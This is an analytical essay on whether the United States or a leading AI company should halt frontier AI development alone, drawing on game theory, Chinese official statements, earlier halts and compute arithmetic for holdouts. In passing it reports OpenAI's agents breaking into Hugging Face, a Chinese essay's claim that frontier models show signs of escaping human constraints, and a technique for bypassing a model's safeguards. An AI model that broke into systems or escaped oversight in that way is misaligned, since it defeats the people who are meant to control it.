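The result about information has not held up well. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager assume that the leading team is more likely to win but not certain to. They found that information about rivals has two opposing effects. Teams cut back on safety when they learn they are close together, but compete less fiercely when they learn they are far apart. The second effect is usually larger, so openness usually makes the race safer. They also found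 that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning.

The size of the lead therefore matters to a leader considering a halt. A follower that knows it is two years behind has little reason to cut corners. A long halt erases that lead, and if the leader then resumes development, the two will be in the close race that is most dangerous in both models.

These models assume competitors want to win. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states that only want to be safe can end up competing just as hard. When one state arms itself for defence, its neighbours become less secure and arm in response. Jervis thought the problem was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when others can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. An intelligence explosion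 could give the first developer to reach it a decisive advantage, and safety research, chip purchases and export controls can all look like preparations to win.

Jervis also suggested three ways to make cooperation more likely: raise the gains from mutual cooperation, reduce the loss to a state that cooperates alone, and give each side more reason to expect the other to cooperate. A lone halt does only the third. The leader would still bear the full loss if rivals continued, unless its lead was long enough for it to restart in time.

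In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even a self-interested country should not race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They think racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear conflict, and leave too little time for safety research. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, and think cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would secure most of the same benefits. If they are right, the real situation is closer to the assurance game. But a rival acts on its own beliefs about the payoffs, so a government that wrongly thinks it can control a superintelligence will behave as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma.

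### A warning, or a bargaining chip given away

Some people want the leader to stop first because they hope a halt would change what others believe. The "raise awareness" half of SURA's name refers to this hope. Companies often warn that their products are dangerous while continuing to build them, which makes the warnings easy to dismiss. A leader that gave up revenue and its place at the frontier would be much harder to ignore, especially if it published the evidence that led it to stop.

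How much a rival should learn from a halt depends on what else might explain it. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of AI is uncontrollable, and that the leader would halt half the time if it were and 5% of the time if it were not. After seeing a halt, the rival should raise its estimate to 71%. But if it thinks the leader would halt 40% of the time even if the AI were controllable, perhaps because of technical trouble or to lure others into slowing down, the estimate should rise only to 24%. A halt is therefore a stronger warning when the leader gives up a lot by halting or publishes its evidence.

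The case against stopping first is that the leader gives up something it could trade. If China wants American companies to slow down, the United States can ask for a Chinese slowdown in return. Once the American companies have stopped, China already has what it wanted. The threat to reach superintelligence first also weakens as the American lead shrinks. The United States would keep its chip controls and could restart, but each month that it halted and China did not would weaken its bargaining position.

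A lone halt could lead some rivals to stop and others to speed up. Suppose that if the rival fears losing control, the chance of an eventual joint halt is 50% when the leader stops first and 20% when it negotiates while continuing. If the rival is confident, suppose the chance is 5% when the leader stops first and 15% when it continues. Stopping first then makes a joint halt more likely if the probability that the rival is afraid is above 25%.

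That alone doesn't justify stopping first, because the attempt may fail. If *p*₀ is the overall chance of a joint halt when the leader continues, and *p*₁ the chance when it stops first, the highest cost worth risking is:

*(p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₁)*

This is the cost of a lone halt that nobody joins, as a share of what a joint halt would be worth.

| Chance that the rival is afraid | Joint halt if the leader continues | Joint halt if it stops first | Highest cost worth risking |
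|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5% | 9.5% | Below zero |
| 40% | 17% | 23% | 8% |
| 60% | 18% | 32% | 21% |
| 80% | 19% | 41% | 37% |

These probabilities are invented, but they show where supporters and opponents of stopping first might disagree. With a 40% chance that the rival is afraid, stopping first makes a joint halt more likely, but it is still a mistake if the loss from failure would exceed 8% of the value of success. A short halt reduces that loss but is also a weaker warning. Yudkowsky and Soares expect everyone to die when anyone builds a superintelligence, so for them a failed halt could be a gain if it caused some delay. Stopping first could then be worthwhile even in the top row.

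### What China has said

The most relevant rival is the Chinese government, and its first response to talk of slowing down was hostile. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, includes the views of several Chinese experts. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said the American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

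Ma was objecting to a proposal that would have preserved the American lead. An American halt would remove that objection because the companies would have stopped developing frontier AI. The reaction in September is therefore poor evidence of how China would respond to a real halt, though it suggests that officials would look for a hidden motive.

The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, who says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su describes AI as central to China's sovereignty. But in the same month, China issued the third edition of its AI safety framework, which covers recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who pointed out the new edition, sees more common ground between Amodei and the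 Chinese government than people might assume.

The clearest Chinese warning about an intelligence explosion appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *What Real Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

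The essay does not propose slowing down. It calls on countries to set firm safety limits, keep AI under human control and leave industry room to experiment. Since a broad agreement is unlikely soon, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), which the website published in July after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, similarly argued for governing AI faster while developing it, rather than refusing to develop it.

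According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China analyst Matt Sheehan thinks the November essay contains the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and some Chinese readers understand the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Because a party journal addresses the party's own officials, the essay is probably better evidence of real concern than a diplomatic statement would be, but it is still far from evidence that China would stop.

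Chinese developers sound less worried. Z.ai (Zhipu) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, these companies seem to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. A company with those beliefs would see a rival's halt as an opportunity. It would also struggle to see why it should join the halt, because it expects better AI research tools rather than a loss of control.

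These beliefs could change quickly. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion from July 2026, one speaker says that China treats AI as a normal technology to be made cheaply and exported widely, but has no doubt that the government could change course if it met something much scarier. This supports the idea that a halt could serve as a warning, though an actual disaster might persuade China more than an American company's fear of one.

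### The Trump–Xi statements

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI twice this autumn. In late September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so some of their later remarks sound more dramatic than they were.

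Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure AI always remains under human control. China's state news agency reported that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global rules on AI the same day.

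On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends a narrower agreement from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi said that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). But Ordoñez found little of substance in what Trump announced (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

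None of these statements limits how capable either country's AI may become. A country could keep humans in charge of all its weapons and still start an intelligence explosion. Xi's call for human control is compatible with joining a halt, but a government that hoped to slow the Americans while continuing its own development would say the same thing.

The statements give equally little reason to expect an American government to stop first. In September Trump argued that winning the race would help to deal with AI's risks (AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)), which is how a confident player in the prisoner's dilemma reasons. Chinese officials who heard that would have grounds to doubt that an American halt would last.

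If America halted in the near future, China would therefore most likely carry on. Whether it would also speed up is less clear. Its companies don't have enough chips to go much faster, and pooling those chips in a national project would divert them from the applications the government is promoting. The government had also been blocking imports of Nvidia chips, which suggests that China is not yet making an all-out effort to reach an intelligence explosion, though an American halt might change its priorities.

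### Using throttling to get a deal

If China would not follow a halt voluntarily, the United States could try to make continuing less attractive. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026), published on 6 October by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It argues that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, presents the threat as something to bargain away.

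The most obvious way to throttle a rival is to restrict its supply of chips. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a rival gets 4 by continuing alone and 3 by joining a halt. If restrictions reduced the value of continuing by more than 1, the rival would do better to join. If a deal froze China in second place and was therefore worth only 2 to it, the restrictions would have to reduce that value by more than 2. Offering more equal terms would reduce the pressure needed.

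A lone halt would not necessarily give away all of the leader's bargaining power. The American government could stop its own companies and keep its controls on chip exports to China until China stopped too. A company could not do the same, since it has no power over export controls.

The plan has become harder to carry out since October. Nvidia has stopped its sales to China, and new American limits on overseas data centres came on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as a test of the fragile détente. The United States now has fewer restrictions left to threaten, so more of its leverage lies in offering to lift existing ones.

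If the United States lifted its chip export controls, China would keep the chips it had already received even if the deal collapsed. Alexander estimates that large chip sales could shorten America's lead by eight months or more. The United States could release chips gradually as inspectors confirmed compliance, or let China rent them in places where the supplier could switch them off. China might refuse either arrangement because it would leave the Americans in control.

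Threats could also make China race harder. A government that expects to lose its chip supply has reason to use its existing chips as fast as possible and to spend more on making its own. The threat also weakens as China's own chips improve. China can retaliate too, as it did in 2025 when it restricted rare earth exports during its trade dispute with the United States.

Jervis's security dilemma applies here too, because China can't easily tell whether a restriction is meant to bring about a mutual halt or to win the race. Qing Yuan argues that unilateral export controls have already reduced trust between the major powers and held up cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. To convince China that it wants a mutual halt, the United States would have to say in advance which Chinese actions would end the restrictions, and accept matching limits on its own companies. If American companies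 had already stopped, China would have less reason to think the restrictions were meant to help them win.

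## What earlier one-sided halts led to

Nobody has halted frontier AI, so evidence of how rivals respond to a one-sided halt has to come from halts of other technologies. How well each case applies to AI depends mainly on how much others stood to gain by continuing, how easily they could hide the work, and how many of them could do it.

| Halt | What others could gain by continuing | Could they hide it? | Who could continue |
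|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Possibly a permanent lead | Research more easily than large data centres | A few companies, or one or two countries |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientific credit | Only until they published | A small number of laboratories |
| Biological weapons, from 1969 | Little, for a nuclear power | Yes, for decades | Many countries |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Better weapons, but no decisive advantage | Not in the atmosphere | Three countries, then four |
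| Stem cell funding, 2001–09 | Scientific credit and possible treatments | No need, because the work was legal | Hundreds of laboratories |
| Carbon pricing | Sales and cheaper fuel | No need | Nearly every country |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publicity | No need | Dozens of research groups |
| Anthropic's models, 2026 | Customers | No need | A few companies |

### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Some of these experiments would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. Others would have joined DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Several of the signatories led the field, so they were putting off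 experiments of their own.

The 1974 moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. There is no record of anyone breaking the moratorium, and hardly any work moved elsewhere. It is the best historical example of leaders stopping first and others joining them, and it happened without a treaty or inspectors.

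But scientists gave up little, because the halt was short and narrow and most other work with recombinant DNA continued. The few laboratories that had mastered the technique mostly relied on public funding, and a scientist who ignored the letter could earn credit only by publishing the results, which would have exposed the breach. Companies had barely entered the field (Genentech, the industry's pioneer, opened in 1976). An AI developer, by contrast, can profit from a better model without revealing how it was made.

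### Biological weapons

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States lost little by this decision, because it had nuclear weapons and its military doubted that germs would be reliable in battle. The decision helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons and which the Soviet Union signed.

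The American halt has held for 57 years, but after it began the Soviet government secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as civilian and used the new genetic techniques to make germs more dangerous. Soviet scientists were at Asilomar during this work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

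The Soviet biological weapons programme dated from the 1920s, and Soviet biologists who had fallen behind in genetics had their own reasons to want military money. The American halt therefore did not move the work to the Soviet Union. But it clearly failed as a signal. Some Soviet officials thought it was a trick, and a suspicious rival might think the same of an American halt in AI.

The Soviet programme also supports Belrose's fear that hidden work would be less careful. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. However, the programme had always been secret, so the American halt didn't cause the secrecy.

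The Soviet Union had little competition in the field for two decades but gained very little from it, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. The comparison with AI is weakest on this point, since a hidden project that set off an intelligence explosion might leave its rivals with no means of deterrence.

### Nuclear tests

The nuclear test moratorium began with a one-sided halt, though it is usually described as a joint one. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished a series of tests, so it gave up little at first by stopping. The Americans went ahead with a series they had already planned and exploded 35 devices in the Pacific between April and August.

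After that series ended, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union also held back. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September, ending its one-sided halt after six months, but by early November all three countries had stopped. The Soviet halt and public alarm about radioactive fallout may have helped bring about the joint halt, but neither side stopped for long until both had run the tests they wanted.

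The joint moratorium held for 34 months without a treaty. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960 and three more over the next fourteen months. The other three countries did not immediately resume testing. When the Soviet government later did, it gave the French tests as one of its reasons.

The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961 and carried out 57 tests by the end of the year, including the largest ever, at 50 megatons. At its 1958 rate of 36 tests a year, it would have carried out about a hundred during the pause, so it made up more than half of them in four months. The United States tested underground within about two weeks, but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962 because it had let its test organisation run down.

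A country that halts AI would therefore need to keep enough staff and equipment to restart quickly. It would also have less warning than the Americans had. The Soviets prepared in secret, but their explosions were easy to detect, and each test improved their arsenal only a little. A hidden training run would produce no such signal, and one success might matter far more than a bomb test. Weapons laboratories kept designing bombs throughout the moratorium, just as AI companies could keep working on algorithms if a halt covered only large training runs.

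### Stem cell research

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to work on cells that scientists had already extracted by that date. These cells can turn into almost any kind of cell in the body, but many Americans consider it wrong to extract them from embryos. The restriction lasted until March 2009, but states, companies and charities could still fund research on any embryonic stem cells.

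Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated how much research the policy prevented. They tracked papers that cited the main discoveries made before the policy, and compared them with papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that emerged at about the same time and faced no such restriction. American stem cell research fell 35–40% below its expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and output then recovered. Scientists at elite universities found other funding, and output fell less among those who worked with foreign partners.

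*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers published up to 2010 and found no significant effect on the overall amount of American research. The table gives each group's share of the world's papers, with two other fields for comparison.

| Where the research took place | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
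|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with permissive rules | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with strict rules | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both found an early dip, but scientists published only 42 papers on embryonic stem cells in the field's first five years, so the dip hardly shows in a total made up mostly of later papers. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found that the American share of embryonic stem cell research rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 31% in 2006–2008, while the American share of research on RNA interference fell from 47% to 34%.

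Much of the work moved to other American funders. States provided $250 million in 2007, and *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* notes that state funding exceeded federal funding in some years. Research became concentrated in the states that paid for it, above all California. American scientists also turned to partners in permissive countries, and almost 30% of their papers had foreign co-authors. Vakili and colleagues also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people said American reluctance gave their countries a real chance in the field.

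The countries with strict rules, such as Germany, Italy and Japan, are a better guide to a compulsory halt, because most of them made the research itself illegal. Their share of embryonic stem cell papers was less than half their share in either comparison field. A ban evidently reduces domestic research much more than cutting off one source of funding does. But it isn't clear how much of the missing research moved abroad, because shares add up to about 100% even if the world does less research.

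The stem cell funding case suggests that loopholes could weaken a halt on AI. If the American government only withdrew its own support from frontier companies, it would achieve even less than Bush did, since private investors already pay for most of the work. The case offers little evidence about a race, because stem cell laboratories published their results and none could shut the others out by getting there first.

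### Measured carbon leakage

Climate policy is the only one of these cases in which economists have estimated leakage many times over. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 studies in a meta-analysis that a journal published in 2014. However, all 310 were predictions from economic models. The newest meta-analysis, by Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, covers both models and measurements. (An emissions trading system caps pollution and makes companies hold a permit for each tonne.)

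To measure leakage after the fact, economists have to estimate what would have happened without the policy. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) used differences in energy prices, which have varied more than carbon prices. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) examined whether companies that came under the European Union's emissions trading system moved their emissions to their own plants elsewhere. *Empirical evidence and projections of carbon leakage* (Caron, 2022) reviewed both kinds of evidence.

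| Source | Evidence | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Branger and Quirion | 25 modelling studies | Typically 5–25%, mean 14% |
| Chen and colleagues | 25 modelling studies of emissions trading | −8% to 90%, mean 27% |
| Misch and Wingender | Measurements from 38 countries, 2005–2015 | Average 25% |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | Measurements inside 1,122 multinationals, 2007–2014 | None found; rates above 14% ruled out |
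| Caron | Review of models and measurements | 10–30% on average |

Misch and Wingender found that a 10% rise in an industry's energy price cuts its emissions by about 5% and the carbon in its exports by about 3%. They assume that foreign producers make up for lost exports and for any extra imports, so that:

*leakage = (fall in carbon exported + rise in carbon imported) ÷ fall in domestic emissions*

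By this measure, leakage is only 7% for the United States, where exports account for about 9% of emissions, but 38% for Austria, where they account for 57%. AI is closer to Austria's case, since a company can sell access to its models almost anywhere in the world. These figures may be too low because the calculation leaves out the effect of cheaper fuel abroad.

Low leakage rates may also reflect weak policies. In the years Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied, European permits were cheap and the most exposed industries got many of them free. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, found leakage in French imports that became significant only from 2013, as the system tightened. By 2019 the average French manufacturer bought 34% of its imports of regulated products from outside the EU, compared with the 29.7% it would have bought without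 the policy. This shift in sourcing is not a leakage rate, but it suggests that a stronger policy could cause more leakage.

Chen and colleagues found good evidence that emissions trading systems had shifted investment, but little sign that they had shifted trade in goods. Even China's pilot schemes, with an average carbon price of about $5 a tonne, led companies to invest in places the schemes didn't cover. New factories take years to affect emissions, so short studies can miss the effect. In *Global Spillovers of Carbon Taxes*, Känzig, Marenz and Olbert found that European carbon prices had raised emissions at multinationals' African subsidiaries, though probably not by enough to undo Europe's cuts.

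### Why carbon leakage stays below 100%

Most of the pollution that a carbon price prevents is unlikely to reappear abroad. Suppose a cement company cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes. Cleaner fuel saves 60 tonnes, and another 20 are saved because higher prices lead builders to use less cement. The other 20 come from sales lost to foreign companies. If those companies are equally clean, emissions abroad rise by 20 tonnes, so leakage is 20%. Leakage would exceed 100% only if the foreign companies emitted more than five times as much per bag of cement.

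Distance also protects domestic producers. Caron found that the costs of trade are generally large compared with the differences in energy prices that climate policies cause. Companies that have already paid for a factory are slow to abandon it. When one country burns less fuel, the price falls and other countries burn more, which in most models causes more leakage than lost sales do. But lower prices also lead producers to extract less, so other countries don't burn everything the first country saved.

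One-sided climate policies can also reduce emissions elsewhere. *Climate policy and the 'carbon haven' effect* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) partly credits European wind power subsidies, which improved the technology, for the growth of China's wind capacity from 2.6 gigawatts in 2006 to 75 in 2012. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that regulated companies had reduced their emissions outside Europe too. Branger and Quirion knew of only one model that had produced leakage above 100%, meaning that emissions rose elsewhere by more than they fell under the policy.

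Few of these protections would apply to a halt in AI. A developer can't comply by doing the same frontier research more cleanly, and its customers would still want better models. Shipping costs don't protect it from foreign competitors either. The stock of chips is the closest equivalent to an expensive factory, since a rival can't expand it quickly. Safety research, the closest equivalent to cleaner technology, might spread to rivals if the halted developer published it.

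Carbon leakage figures also leave out whatever others would have done anyway, so the follower in the earlier timeline would count as zero leakage even though it set off an intelligence explosion in month 30. The climate evidence therefore gives reason to doubt that rivals would greatly speed up, but not that they would eventually set off an intelligence explosion.

According to Chen and colleagues, models also predict about 4.7 percentage points less leakage for each additional 10 percentage points of global emissions that a policy covers. Leakage also depends on which countries join. In one model they cite, leakage through trade falls from 28% to 3% if China joins Europe's effort.

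### Two interruptions to AI releases

AI companies have held back or withdrawn finished models, but doing so doesn't stop development. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and disinformation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

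Other developers didn't wait. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used about $50,000 worth of computing to train their own version of the full model, and published it. Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large the same month. But Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had announced in June that he would publish a copy, changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

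The public therefore had a replica of GPT-2, the model OpenAI had withheld, within six months. The halt was easy to get around because replicating GPT-2 cost less than some new cars and OpenAI had explained its general method. Replicating a frontier model today takes vastly more compute. OpenAI itself kept developing larger models, and in 2020 it announced GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

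Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models in June 2026 to comply with a US government order. On 12 June the Commerce Department required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because that was the only way to be sure of complying. Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

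Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep the ability to find such flaws from the public.

The interruption lasted 19 days. According to Aaj TV's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again in late June and then lifted the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

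Anthropic's customers could use its older models in the meantime or go to a competitor, and it is unclear how many did either. OpenAI, the best-placed competitor, couldn't take full advantage because the government had also asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW. Nineteen days was far too short for anyone to train a frontier model in response, so the episode can't show whether a longer halt would have helped rivals overtake Anthropic.

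Losing access to the models may have slowed some research by Anthropic's foreign employees, but the order did not stop the company from training successor models.

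## How much of the world a halt would have to cover

A halt can leave out some developers and still prevent an intelligence explosion, but only if none of them, alone or together, can reach self-sustaining AI research while it lasts. Research is self-sustaining when AI systems keep producing better AI systems without help from a more advanced developer elsewhere. Whether a halt works therefore depends on how long it lasts as well as whom it covers. One that leaves out a small developer might work for two years but fail in the fifth.

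### How long a holdout would need

A holdout is a state or developer that stays outside the halt. To reach self-sustaining research, it needs a certain amount of effective compute, which is its hardware multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, then:

*holdout's time in years = ln(needed compute ÷ available compute) ÷ growth rate*

The growth rate is the natural logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If a holdout has 1% of the compute it needs, the numerator is ln(100), or about 4.6. The holdout then needs about 6.6 years if effective compute doubles each year (a growth rate of 0.69), or two years if it grows tenfold each year (a growth rate of 2.3).

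Taking chips away from holdouts would delay them only to a limited extent, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the reduction. A holdout that loses nine-tenths of its chips falls back 3.3 years if its effective compute doubles each year, but only one year if it grows tenfold a year. Slowing its growth works better, because halving the growth rate doubles the total time it needs to reach a given level of effective compute. Pooling chips helps holdouts to a similarly limited extent. Five equal holdouts that combined their chips would save 2.3 years in the slow case and about eight months in the fast one.

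The equation also shows how small a holdout must be for a halt of a given length to work. The think tank CNAS estimates that better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of reaching a given level of capability about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. A holdout whose effective compute grew that fast would defeat a five-year halt if it started with more than a thousandth of what it needed. For a ten-year halt, the limit would be a millionth. CNAS also points out that developers without the newest chips fall further and further behind the frontier, but a halt could not rely on this, because the frontier would stand still.

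The AI Futures Project is much more hopeful. In *Introducing Plan A*, it says it thinks that if China hid 1.5% of its chips and used them for a secret project, the project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. If an explosion took as much compute as all of China's chips provide, that estimate would hold only if the project's effective compute grew by no more than about 50% a year. Growth that slow is plausible only if the project gets few new chips and few new algorithms from other developers.

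### Why limits on chips may not be enough

Suppose a holdout has 1% of the compute it needs and every chip maker refuses to supply it. Its hardware stops growing, but its algorithms can still improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's 2025 draft treaty, assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the holdout's existing chips would be enough after 4.2 years. If a fifth of its chips wore out every year, it would take 5.3 years.

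The true rate is very uncertain. One estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), based on Meta's LLaMA models, is a fivefold gain each year, with a 95% interval from twofold to tenfold. Across that interval, a holdout with a fixed stock of chips would need between 2 and 6.6 years. Progress can also come in jumps. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would save the holdout nearly two years, and the countries observing the halt might have little warning.

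A small holdout may do worse than this, because much algorithmic progress pays off only at large scale, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for very small training runs it could be only 20-fold by the paper's estimate. Those runs use about a millionth of the computing at which the MIRI draft starts to require monitoring, so the low figure is more reassuring about home computers than about a state project with thousands of chips.

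The other reason is that finding better algorithms requires experiments, which require chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress this way. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. If that is right, a holdout with a fixed supply of chips would improve ever more slowly, and limits on chips might be nearly enough. But the paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable and that it rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, so the model isn't evidence that chip limits would prevent one.

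How much compute a holdout needs also depends on when the halt begins. The MIRI draft mostly restricts training, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to do much AI research by themselves. If a holdout has a copy of a model that can automate AI research when the halt begins, it can skip the training and needs only enough chips to run the model and test the model's ideas. A treaty would then have to control how people use existing models as well, which would probably require more invasive inspections, according to the draft. Less than a year after that assessment of the models, employees of frontier companies were warning that their companies might be close to automating AI research.

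### Five levels of coverage

A wider halt can help by leaving only smaller projects uncovered or by making it harder for those projects to grow. This example uses invented figures to show how much each effect matters. Each leading American company has 20% of the compute it would need for an intelligence explosion, a pooled Chinese project has 10%, and the largest project anyone could assemble elsewhere has 2%. Algorithms become three times as efficient each year while America or China works on them, and twice as efficient if neither does.

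| Who halts | Largest project left out | Yearly growth of its chips | Time it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | Another American company | Fourfold | 8 months |
| The United States | A pooled Chinese project | Twofold | 15 months |
| The United States and its allies | A pooled Chinese project | 20% | 22 months |
| The United States and China | A new project elsewhere | Twofold | 2.8 years |
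| Those two and the chip-producing states | A new project elsewhere | None | 5.6 years |

If only one company halts, leakage is almost immediate. In the example, the rival starts level with the halted company, so the explosion happens when it would have without the halt.

If the whole United States halts, leakage would be mainly to China. The MIRI draft estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, though it would still have to get from today's frontier to superintelligence. Adding America's allies would stop smaller developers such as Mistral. More importantly, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could then withhold chips, memory and chip-making machines from China. China would still have its existing chips and the factories it is building, so leakage would be slower but eventually total.

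If the United States and China halted, no other country would have a developer close to the frontier. According to the MIRI draft, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. A new project would have to buy most of its chips from a few factories, and whether it could would depend on countries that had not joined the halt.

In the example, bringing in those countries doubles the time the holdout needs, even though it keeps all its chips. MIRI argues in a follow-up post that if the United States, China and their close allies all joined, outsiders would find it "virtually impossible" to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Outsiders could still use old chips, published models and better algorithms. If the members also restricted AI research, and this slowed the improvement in the holdout's algorithms to 50% a year, the holdout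 would need 9.6 years instead of 5.6.

Taiwan is the most awkward of these states to include, because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise it as a country. The MIRI draft suggests copying Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States.

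### The 2025 draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team designed its draft agreement to meet a very strict test of coverage. The agreement aims for worldwide membership and would last indefinitely, potentially for decades. The United States and China would start it and form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body would track chips and propose changes to the limits.

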